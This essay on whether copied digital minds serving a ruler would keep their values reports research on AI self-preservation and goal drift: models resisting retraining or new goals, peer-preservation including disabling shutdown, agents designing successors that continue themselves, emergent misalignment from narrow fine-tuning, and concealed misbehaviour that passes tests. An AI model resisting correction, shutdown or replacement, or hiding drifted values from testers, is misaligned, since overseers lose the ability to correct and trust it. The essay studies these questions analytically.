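A digital society should be more likely to survive than a human one, since it could run without sunlight or crops and would not catch diseases. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that harmful software would be unlikely to evolve by accident. Biological diseases evolve because errors in copying their genes produce variants, some of which spread better. Error correction would remove almost all such variants in software, although copies with different experiences would still differ a little.

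Nobody knows how much these advantages would reduce the risk. If they reduced it a hundredfold, to one in 100 million a year, the administration would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance for a billion. To improve those odds, it would probably have to leave Earth long before the Sun forced it to. If it kept copies in two solar systems, each with the same risk, and could replace a lost copy within 10,000 years, the chance of losing both would be about 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, low enough to make survival for a billion years likely.

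Keeping copies far apart would give little protection against a mistake in the archive's own software. If every site runs the same repair program, one bad update could overwrite all the good copies, even those at other stars, because the update can be sent there in a message. A deliberate attack could also strike every site at once. The administration could update one site at a time, wait to see the effects, and keep some copies that the repair program can read but not change. These precautions should prevent most such losses. But no test could show that the remaining risk is below one loss in 100 billion years, so the administration would have to rely on having thought of every important cause of loss.

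Storing values for a million years would be much easier. Shared disasters would only have to be rarer than about one in 100 million years, and the copies would need far less protection from random flips. The case for survival over a billion years depends more on how independent the sites are than on how many copies each one holds.

### A correct answer the ruler would hate

Even perfect error correction does not prevent value drift. If the ruler's saved mind runs on five healthy machines and reads the argument about souls on each, all five copies may lose their faith. They would still agree with each other, so the vote would not correct the change.

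## Does a mind keep its values while it learns?

How a mind holds its values determines whether learning can change them, as the argument about souls might. This is the main technical disagreement between people who expect loyal copies to preserve a ruler's values and people who expect the values to drift.

### A separate file or a web of habits

A traditional chess program keeps its goal separate from its skill. One short piece of code defines a win, and the rest searches for moves that lead to one. A programmer can add a library of openings without changing that goal. If the ruler's clerks worked like this, they could study tax law for a century without wanting anything new. The ruler would only need to protect the small file that defines their goals, and error correction could do that.

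*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) describes human honesty, by contrast, as spread through a person's perception, habits and memories. Honest people notice deception, find it hard to be evasive and remember how lies have hurt them. Because no single part of the brain holds the value, ordinary experience can strengthen or weaken it. A clerk with values of this kind might grow harsher after years of dealing with tax cheats, without deciding to.

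*AGI and Lock-in* lists the usual causes of change in human values: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. The paper suggests that changing values in these ways helped our ancestors. Evolution gave people only rough substitutes for the explicit goal of leaving descendants, and the most useful substitutes vary with age and circumstances. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could perhaps leave out most of these causes, but not new information, because an AI that learned nothing would soon be useless.

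### Why a mind might guard its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most capable agents would protect their goals without being told to, because an agent judges every option by its current goals. Suppose a devout clerk considers a course of study that would make it an atheist. It turns the course down because it foresees that its later self would no longer enforce religious law, which is a bad result by its present standards. Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as keeping their final goals intact. Researchers have also found that some language models resist retraining that conflicts with their existing values.

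Omohundro's argument implies that the clerk has a motive to avoid value drift, but not that it can foresee drift. The clerk can refuse a course on the case for atheism, but it has no reason to refuse the next tax file, even if ten thousand such files would slowly change what it cares about.

The motive also applies to whatever goals the clerk has at the time, so once its goals have drifted, the clerk has the same reason to avoid a reset that it once had to avoid the course.

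### When a goal no longer fits the world

Even a goal stored in a separate file has to refer to something. When an agent replaces its picture of the world, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in 2011.

Suppose the ruler's religion forbids killing. When the ruler saved the file, killing someone stopped their body, ended their mind and took away their future all at once. Now a citizen smashes the computer that runs a neighbour, and the neighbour restarts from a state saved the day before, losing only a day of memories. The file is undamaged and still contains the word "killing", but the clerk doesn't know whether to charge the citizen with murder, or whether the administration kills a million of its own staff every week.

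De Blanc suggested that the agent translate its old model into its new one by finding the new states that respond to its actions most like the old states did, then transferring its preferences to them. This works well if the new model mainly adds detail. It helps less with the neighbour, whose destruction resembles death for a few hours and a long sleep after that. Two translations may fit the old concept equally well but lead to opposite verdicts.

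Resets can't prevent such a crisis, because it comes from a change in the world, and a fresh copy would face the same problem. The administration could have the judges settle it, but their ruling would add something to the ruler's values that the file never contained.

### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises when a mind designs its own replacement. Suppose a clerk acts only if it can prove, within a formal system T, that an action is safe by the ruler's standards. It wants to build a more capable clerk that also relies on T. The new clerk will think of actions that the old one can't foresee, so the old clerk needs a general guarantee:

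For every action A, if T proves that A is safe, then A is safe.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It applies to any system that can express basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. Such a system can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. If T gave the guarantee for every action, T would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The clerk can still vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but if every generation did this, each could prove less than the one before.

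Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Researchers have since found partial ways around it. Some early attempts allowed an agent to trust its equals but let it postpone its task forever, since it could always prove that a later version would do the work. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without waiting for proofs. A reasoner that uses it eventually learns to trust its own future probabilities. However, the result concerns beliefs rather than goals, and the method needs far too much computing to be practical.

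The obstacle matters little for a weekly reset, because the administration already knows how the fresh copy behaves, and institutions rely on officials every day without proving anything about them. It matters more for a long series of improved clerks. Suppose the administration upgrades its clerks once a year for a million years and can't undo a mistake. For a 99 per cent chance that the clerks' values never shift, the risk of a shift at each upgrade would have to be below about one in 100 million. No practical amount of testing could show that the risk is that low, though a proof might.

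### Drift during a long job

Goertzel complains that such arguments concern agents nobody has built, so careful thinkers can disagree for decades with nothing to settle the matter. Language models are much simpler than the ruler's clerks, but researchers can test them.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models act as portfolio managers at an imaginary investment firm. Each model received a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the firm invested in. During 30 simulated quarters, news stories and emails then pushed the model towards a competing goal, such as higher profits, but never ordered it to change course. The researchers ran each test 20 times and scored drift from 0 (no more than in a run without pressure) to 1 (the most possible).

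When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt also told the model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch back in 240 runs, including some with 64 such quarters, although it was occasionally slow to sell its old shares. Most of the models were better at stopping purchases of the wrong shares than at selling those they already had.

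To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated one fragment of text. The models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The models seem to have imitated whatever they had done in the record. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

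A reset would eliminate this kind of drift, because a fresh session has no record to imitate. But the goals came from a prompt, so the experiment can't show whether values learned in training would last through a long job.

Newer models keep their goals better under pressure, but some still pick up drift from another model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with clearer instructions, and every model except GPT-4o mini stayed on its goal for all 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. They then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them continue it for ten quarters. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. The effect depends on the task, because nearly all the models returned to their assigned goal in a simulated emergency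 room where they had to put insured patients first.

This is a serious problem for short shifts. A fresh tax inspector taking over a case has to read the file. If the previous inspector had begun to favour one family, the file will record those favours, and the new inspector may continue them despite the reset.

Menon and colleagues also changed some models' goals partway through a run by editing the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A ruler whose copies are meant to follow current orders would have to worry that a long record of past work could outweigh a new order.

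An agent's own notes can change its behaviour even if nobody intends it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that drew lessons from its past work and read them before starting new tasks. Its weights stayed the same, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In a separate simulation of service work, behaviour could change suddenly after a particular incident. An AI official on a two-year investigation couldn't avoid this problem by simply deleting its notes, because it would need them for the work.

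### One narrow lesson

When the administration revises the clerks' saved state, it changes the mind itself. The nearest equivalent for a language model is fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model.

In work first reported in February 2025 and published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time. It also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and declared that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of harmless questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

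Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. If the ruler's trainers teach clerks to lie to suspected fraudsters, the clerks might become more willing to lie to everyone, including the ruler, unless the training makes clear why these lies are acceptable.

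This is evidence against a neat separation of skills from values, at least in present models, though later work complicates the picture. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment on a Qwen model in which researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity that carried the misalignment. When they added this direction to the normal model, up to 50 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model corrected the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that different narrow datasets push a model in nearly the same direction, perhaps because a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one.

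So a model may have a compact control for its general tendency towards good or bad conduct, which the ruler's testers could monitor. But the ruler has much more specific values, such as strict enforcement of the marriage law with some mercy for the poor. The experiments don't show that any model stores a combination like that in one place.

Tests can also miss the damage. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data. Mixing harmless data into the training, or training on harmless data afterwards, hid the problem from general tests without removing it. A clerk that had learned to lie in fraud cases might pass every honesty test that didn't mention fraud.

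Returning to the state before the training would undo all of this. But if the testers approve the flawed revision, every weekly reset will restore the flaw. How often ordinary learning has such effects remains uncertain, because Betley and colleagues chose deliberately harmful examples, and most of the later studies used data that other models had at least partly written.

### Traits that pass between relatives

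The administration could train new clerks on the work of experienced ones instead of writing lessons for them. It might have censors remove anything disloyal from the work first, but this may not be enough to keep disloyalty from passing to the new clerks if both groups come from the same original.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before this training.

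Worse traits were passed on in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had been trained on insecure code, the new model gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers had removed all the wrong answers.

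The effect generally required both models to have the same starting weights. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share an origin. The researchers proved a theorem that helps explain this. If two networks start identical and one takes a small step of training, a small step of imitating it can't move the second network away from what the first learned, and will almost always move it closer. This holds whatever kind of output the second network imitates.

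The ruler's clerks all share an origin, so they meet the condition exactly. The censors could read every page of an experienced clerk's work, find nothing wrong, and still pass that clerk's drift on to the next generation by training new clerks on it. Reading the work without training on it is safer in this respect. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it, the model did not pick up the preference. So the danger in an inspector's case file comes from the conduct it openly describes.

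Later studies found subliminal learning less reliable than it first appeared. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect. In one extreme case, the share of a model's answers naming Donald Trump rose from 0.06 per cent to 78 per cent. But preferences for elephants, dogs and tigers moved in the wrong direction, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect.

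In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead, and usually disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. One model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent with the original prompt and 12.9 per cent with no prompt. An administration that could afford full training might therefore avoid much of the problem, although the theorem doesn't depend on LoRA.

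Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how well a preference lasts as it passes from one model to the next. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it produce numbers, trained a fresh copy of the original on those numbers, and repeated this for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, but the rate fell to 55.6 per cent after one generation and 21.1 per cent after ten.

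When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. When they added the internal difference between that generation and the original to an untouched model, that model mentioned owls even without the prompt. A clerk could therefore pass a behavioural test while carrying something it had inherited. The study covers only one harmless preference in one small model. Vo and colleagues had also picked two of their three starting models partly because those models were likely to pass the preference on.

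The most direct support for resets comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, in which Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own outputs. One method rewarded a model for preferring its own answers. With that method, the model's traits could grow stronger over time when each round of training continued from the last, but not when every round restarted from the original model. With the other methods, traits mostly faded or stayed the same. The ruler's trainers should therefore build each revision from the original saved state rather than from the previous revision.

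### What resets leave behind

A simple model shows how much resets can reduce drift. Suppose a loyal copy has a constant hazard rate of drifting of 1 per cent a year and never drifts back. The chance that it has drifted after t years is 1 − e^(−0.01t).

| Time between resets | Drifted copies per million at the end |
|---|---|
| One day | 27 |
| One week | about 190 |
| One year | about 10,000 |
| Ten years | about 95,000 |
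| Sixty years | about 451,000 |

If the ruler's million clerks were reset weekly, about 190 would have drifted by the end of each week, and the next reset would replace them. In jobs that need ten years of context, 9.5 per cent of the copies would have drifted by the end. Even if only one copy in a hundred had such a job, about 950 of these 10,000 officials would have drifted, five times as many as among all the weekly clerks. These long-serving officials would also tend to hold the posts in which drift does the most harm, such as generals, senior investigators and the trainers who revise everyone else.

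Real drift may not be steady. If it needs a long record to build up, as in the trading experiments, weekly resets would work better than the table shows. If a single incident can cause it, they might help much less. Suppose a tenth of the clerks read the argument about souls each week, and it persuades all of them. About 100,000 clerks would have drifted by the end of each week. The reset would restore their faith, but they would be just as easy to persuade the following week.

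The model also assumes that the saved state is sound. Suppose the trainers revise it every year, and each revision has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a shift in values that the tests miss. If each revision builds on the last, the chance that the clerks' values have shifted reaches 63 per cent after a thousand years. Starting each revision from the original would keep the chance that the current one is faulty at 0.1 per cent, but the trainers would then have to teach the original a thousand years of law and history in one course, which could make each revision riskier.

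### When every copy hears the same argument

The ruler could rely on voting among officials in ten-year jobs. If each of five officials has an independent 9.5 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three have drifted is about 0.7 per cent, and with 101 officials a drifted majority is practically impossible.

But copies of one mind share their weaknesses. If a tenth of the 9.5 per cent comes from arguments that reach and persuade every copy, the risk of a drifted majority can't fall below about 1 per cent, however many copies vote.

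Identical minds don't always react the same way. Menon and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same model, so some drift is a matter of chance. Voting still makes a wrong verdict more likely if a misleading argument usually succeeds. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of being persuaded, a panel of five has a 68 per cent chance of reaching the wrong verdict, and a panel of 101 has a chance of about 98 per cent.

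The ruler could instead appoint judges with different designs. The experiments give this some support, since hidden traits rarely passed between unrelated models, and some models recovered from a drifted record when others did not. But the ruler would have to give each design the right values separately, which is less simple than copying one trusted mind. Different designs would also do little to protect against a correct argument, because any good reasoner might accept it.

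*AGI and Lock-in* suggests another safeguard: a supervisor could monitor selected parts of a copy's internal activity for large changes in its goals, without seeing the argument that caused them. The compact direction researchers found in the Qwen model makes this more plausible. The supervisor would know that the copy's values had changed, but not whether the copy had a good reason to change them.

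If all this fails, the administration can still halt technology and inquiry. Doing so would remove the most dangerous kinds of change, including revisions to the clerks' saved state, and so considerably strengthens the case that values would stay stable.

Stagnation would not remove every source of drift. The models in the trading simulation faced no new technology or deep philosophy, only emails from people with other goals, and a frozen society would still contain such people. Citizens could also think of the argument about souls themselves, so the ruler would have to police thought as well as research. And an administration that refuses to learn can't respond well to a danger it has never seen. So stagnation is a fallback for a ruler who has no rivals and happens to avoid serious natural disasters.

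### Values that repair themselves

Goertzel, an AI researcher, would rather build minds whose values recover from damage. He asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states a mind's goal. A language model that takes its goal from a prompt would stop pursuing it. An honest person who lost the explicit thought "I should be honest" would probably form it again, because they would still have the habits and memories that produced it. Goertzel says that a mind "possesses" a goal if its ordinary thinking rebuilds both the goal and the goal's influence on what the mind does.

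*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) aims to keep a mind's goals stable, or let them change at a controlled pace, while the mind deliberately modifies itself. The 2026 proposal also covers accidental changes such as forgetting, corruption and tampering. It defines a number that measures how far a mind is from holding its goal securely. Normal thinking must lower this number, and damage may raise it only in proportion to the size of the damage.

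Whether a mind keeps its values depends on whether repair keeps up with the changes. Suppose that between changes, repair halves the mind's distance from its original values, and that each change, together with any accidental damage, adds at most one unit. Starting from zero, the distance just after each change is at most 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it never exceeds 2. Without repair, it could reach 1,000 after a thousand changes, even though no single change looked alarming. Goertzel therefore wants a checkpoint that approves a change only if the mind has recovered enough from earlier ones. A mind needs both the checkpoint and repair, because the checkpoint can't stop slow accidental damage and repair can't undo a single approved change that is too large.

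Engineers could measure a goal's resilience by copying the mind, deleting different parts of the goal and its supporting memories, and timing the recovery. They might also find that different repairs produce different goals, which would mean that the mind's value had been ambiguous. An enemy could defeat the system by depriving the repair process of computing power, even if the goal itself were untouched. Goertzel has worked out the mathematics and plans to test it on his own AI agents, but his account does not yet include measurements.

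Self-repair would be most useful to the ruler in jobs too long for resets. An investigator could keep two years of memories while its loyalty recovered from whatever it had seen. In a mind with several values, however, repairing one might damage another.

One reader of Goertzel's post made the more basic objection that the measure shows that a mind has moved away from its goal, but not whether the move was damage or a justified change of mind. The checkpoint only compares the size of a change with the mind's capacity for repair. If a judge gave up the ruler's religion after finding a real error in it, the repair process could treat the change as damage and restore the belief.

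That might please a ruler who wanted only the saved values enforced, but it would still be risky, because the process rebuilds whatever goal has become established. If the judge's doubts lasted long enough to spread through its habits and memories, the process could start to preserve them.

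## Would the copies stay loyal, and is it right to make them so?

A mind that preserves its goals perfectly can still be disloyal if those goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. An ambitious ruler and an exact copy agree about religion, taxes and marriage, but each wants the throne for himself. Storing the goals more reliably can't prevent this conflict, because the copy's mind is already working exactly as the ruler's did.

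*AGI and Lock-in* prefers newly designed minds partly for this reason, since an AI could have a goal that doesn't refer to the AI itself, such as the courts enforcing the marriage law. Two copies with that goal would rank all possible outcomes the same way, including those in which one of them no longer exists.

Copies with the same goal could still fight if they disagreed about facts. If one general wrongly concludes that another has drifted and tries to arrest it, the second may take the attempt as proof that the first has drifted. An AI could also acquire an indexical goal by accident, for example if its training rewarded it for winning praise for its own work. Testers could check for such a goal by asking a copy to give up its post to an identical copy that would do the job slightly better.

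### Can selfish copies keep the peace?

Copies of an ambitious ruler might avoid a war for selfish reasons, because each knows how the other thinks. Suppose two of them each command half the army and must decide whether to attack. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of what it wants. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking is better for each copy whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do.

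Identical copies with identical information will probably make the same choice. Under evidential decision theory, this gives each copy a reason to hold back, because its doing so is evidence that the other will too. Under causal decision theory, it gives them no such reason, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) works out when evidential reasoning keeps cooperation stable. Let b be the chance that, if one copy switches from peace to attack, the other switches too. Attacking is then worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5, or 5 − 4b, while peace is worth 3. So peace holds as long as b is at least one half.

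The two copies would easily meet that condition on the day of the copying. But if one then governs the north and the other the south, b will fall as their experiences diverge. The guarantee also weakens as the number of copies grows. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game with n equally similar players, each player's result in equilibrium falls short of the best common choice by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs. If b is 0.99, that limit is 1 per cent for two copies, 63 per cent for a hundred and almost 100 per cent for a million.

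The same researchers had nine language models play a Prisoner's Dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player. Six of them went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of runs at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the players' combined payoff. Cooperation of this kind lasts only while it benefits the model itself, and it was much harder to get with more than two players.

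Knowing that it is dealing with copies of itself can make a model less generous. In one experiment in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four copies of the same model played a 20-round game. Each player received ten points a round and could put some into a pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the players shared it equally. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to promote the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew it was playing copies of itself. Llama 4, instructed to maximise its own payoff, gave less and stopped cooperating earlier when it knew this. Only seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant, so the experiment mainly shows that recognising a copy has no single effect.

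### From family feeling to loyalty

Shulman describes how a self-interested person might still end up with cooperative copies. Suppose A plans to split into B and C, and cares equally about both because each is a version of her own future. Later, B gets a chance to gain one unit by making C lose three. If B cares only about itself, it takes the chance, and A's descendants are two units worse off overall. Because A can foresee this, she has a reason to make B and C care about each other as much as they care about themselves before she splits.

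The timing matters because once the copies exist, B would be glad for C to become more generous but has less reason to do so itself. A also has to care about her copies, which an ambitious ruler might not.

Even if the method works, it produces copies that look after one another, and they need not be loyal to the ruler. A million copies of a trusted aide might decide together that the ruler was treating them badly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight language models tested took steps to protect another model, such as disabling a shutdown process, without being told to. The ruler needs copies that will report and delete one another, so they must care more about the ruler's aims than about each other.

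### What a reset asks of a clerk

Every Friday, the administration deletes a tax inspector and starts a fresh copy from the saved state. It could do this by force, but an inspector that dreads deletion has all week to hide a copy of itself or sabotage the process. Shulman's superorganism avoids this problem because its members accept deletion.

Some copies might accept deletion because they don't think of it as death. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is "Relation R", or psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than personal identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of such links. Shulman suggests that on a view like this, deletion followed by replacement with a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory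 of a wild party.

Philosophers disagree about an easier case, a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers, reported in the blog post *Who Are You?*, about 36 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent that the traveller dies. In the 2020 survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* by Bourget and Chalmers (2023), about 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent death. The second survey covered a wider group of philosophers, so the difference doesn't show that many people changed their minds.

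A reset erases memories that teletransportation would preserve. The traveller who steps out remembers stepping in, but the fresh inspector remembers nothing of the past week, because it is copied from the saved state and not from the inspector it replaces. Someone who shares Parfit's view might consider a week a small loss compared with fifty years of shared memories. An investigator reset after two years of work on a fraud ring would lose much more, including any friendships and opinions formed in that time.

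Other copies might believe that deletion is death and accept it out of duty. Shulman imagines a soldier willing to die for her country. She might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about good results might also agree to be replaced by an emulation that would achieve more.

The ruler doesn't have to persuade most people of this, since every clerk can be a copy of one suitable mind. But both motives are weakest in the copies that most need a reset. An inspector that has lost its faith no longer feels a duty to die for the ruler's religion, and it may take little comfort in a replacement that will undo everything it has come to believe in. The administration would therefore have to reset clerks before they had time to change their minds, or have other copies delete them by force.

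### Teaching a model what "I" means

A designer might be able to choose how a digital mind thinks about its own survival. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained versions of five language models to use "I" to refer to different things. One version of each model learned that "I" meant its weights, and others learned that it meant a single running process, a family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues, which explained what "I" referred to and when it would cease to exist but expressed no wishes or value judgements.

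The researchers then asked each version about an identical copy, and about a proposal to shut down the current model and give its work to a replacement. The table gives the percentage of answers, averaged over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves a needless copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
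| No special training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running process | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

A ruler would want clerks like the models that identified with a goal, because they accepted an identical replacement 95 per cent of the time. The models that identified with a running process would make the worst clerks, because every reset ends the process. But the versions that accepted replacement by a copy also became more willing to approve extra copies of themselves, even when the copies didn't help with the task, so a clerk that accepts deletion might still favour having more clerks like it.

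The models were answering hypothetical questions and could not act on their answers. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, using a method that takes little compute, and did not test whether a version's idea of itself would survive further training.

### Copies that can refuse

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes how a digital person could control whether they are copied or rewound, even on a computer someone else owned. The person would live inside an obfuscated program, which a computer can run without revealing its contents. The program would encrypt and sign each state of the person's mind, and would not run from a state it had not signed. The computer's owner could then not read or edit the person's thoughts.

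The owner could still save the program, send it a message, then restore the saved version and try a different message, repeating this a billion times if necessary. The ruler's testers work in much the same way. To prevent these retries, Christiano adds a small tamper-proof device that stamps each incoming message with a number and never uses the same number twice. The program continues only if the message has the next number in the sequence, so nobody can rewind it to message 500 and send a different one. Making a second copy requires a second device, and the person has to agree to use it.

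Suppose every tax inspector had this protection. Testers could no longer offer the same fresh mind a thousand different bribes. If asked on Friday to be reset to his Monday state, a loyal inspector would agree and a disloyal one would refuse. The ruler could still cut off the disloyal inspector's computing power, because the scheme can't force anyone to keep a person running.

The ruler would then need a replacement. If the original aide had the same protection, the aide would have to approve every new copy, and might stop doing so after learning what happened to earlier ones. The ruler would then depend on the aide's consent, despite having built the administration to avoid needing consent from any official.

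Christiano doesn't expect most digital people ever to have this protection. With current methods, obfuscation would slow a program down by a factor of around ten billion. He would not be surprised if research eventually reduced the slowdown to a factor of two, but it might never fall below ten thousand. The numbered messages also don't protect a person whose earlier, unprotected state is already in someone else's hands. A ruler who owned the computers and the first saved state could ignore these protections unless an outside power enforced them.

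### When the ruler changes or dies

Even clerks that follow current orders need to know whose orders count. In the earlier example of the ruler who loses faith after thirty years, the administration could start the copy of the ruler saved on the first day. Two minds would then remember taking power, and both would say they are the ruler.

The saved copy still believes, so it has a principled reason to overrule its older self. It also has a selfish reason, because it will govern if the clerks accept its authority. An emulation with indexical goals therefore has a personal stake in what it says about the ruler's original values. Giving it no power beyond a single ruling, as with the judges in the case of the two wives, would reduce this problem.

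The ruler could settle the matter in advance with a rule like the one for wills, where the latest instruction prevails if its author was of sound mind. The living ruler's instructions would then take precedence, at least until someone questioned the ruler's mental competence.

If the clerks serve the saved values, the result depends on who can change the archive. A ruler who kept that power could replace the first saved state with one made after the loss of faith, and the clerks would enforce the new values from the next reset. The values are locked in only if the ruler gives up that power and so has to live under the values of their younger self. The ruler has to make that choice before knowing whether they will regret it.

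Clerks that serve reflected values could test whether the ruler's change of mind was an accident, much as the court tested its judges in the case of the two wives. They might start ten copies of the ruler from the first day, let each live through thirty years of reading and argument in a different order, and see how many lose their faith. If nine do, the ruler's new view looks like the result of reflection. If only one does, it looks more like chance. The test would give the clerks a better reason for their answer, but they would still decide what the ten copies read and how many changes of mind were enough.

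A dead ruler can no longer prevail in a disagreement with the copies. The ruler's last order may stand with nobody able to amend it, or the administration may consult a saved state of the ruler. It then has to choose between a state from the first day, when the ruler believed, and one from year thirty, when the ruler had doubts. Somebody also has to decide when to start the saved state, what to tell it and what to do if several copies disagree. Under every kind of loyalty, the copies therefore make the final decisions based on their interpretation of the ruler's values, and written procedures can only limit how they use that power.

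Copies might also resist a living ruler's change of mind. In Hao and Ho's experiment, the models that identified with their goal accepted replacement most readily, but they were 8 percentage points more likely than untrained models to refuse a new goal. Those that identified with their preferences were 24 points more likely to refuse new preferences.

The researchers also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. In 96 per cent of answers, untrained models chose one that would follow the operator. Models that identified with their goal did so in 46 per cent of answers, and in 44 per cent they made the successor a continuation of themselves. A clerk that gladly accepts deletion might therefore be the wrong one to train the next generation of clerks. A ruler who wanted the saved values enforced against all later orders might welcome some of this stubbornness. But the clerks would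 protect whatever goal they had, including one the ruler never intended.

### Fifty-two million deletions a year

Resetting a million clerks every week means 52 million deletions a year, not far below the roughly 60 million annual human deaths. Whether this is a moral disaster or routine maintenance depends on whether the clerks have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake.

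*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human. Its authors accept that AI systems could have moral status too, and they leave open whether the whole institution would be a moral catastrophe. They note that very different minds might be harmed by very different things, and that designers might be able to make minds that resets don't harm.

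Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, examine the problem through the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped and watches what she does. If she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory and alters her mind. It also resets her to whichever state makes her most productive. For office work, she is reset to believe that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday.

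They identify ten ways the company probably wrongs her: creating her, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving, brainwashing, watching, exploiting and confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her political rights. The ruler's scheme involves most of these. Telling a clerk that a coup has succeeded deceives it, reading its thoughts is surveillance, and hiding the argument about souls from it stunts its thinking.

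The ruler might claim self-defence, because a disloyal clerk could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that the company can hardly justify destroying Emma this way, because it chose to create the danger. Giving later copies a pleasant life doesn't help either, because it does nothing for the copies already deleted.

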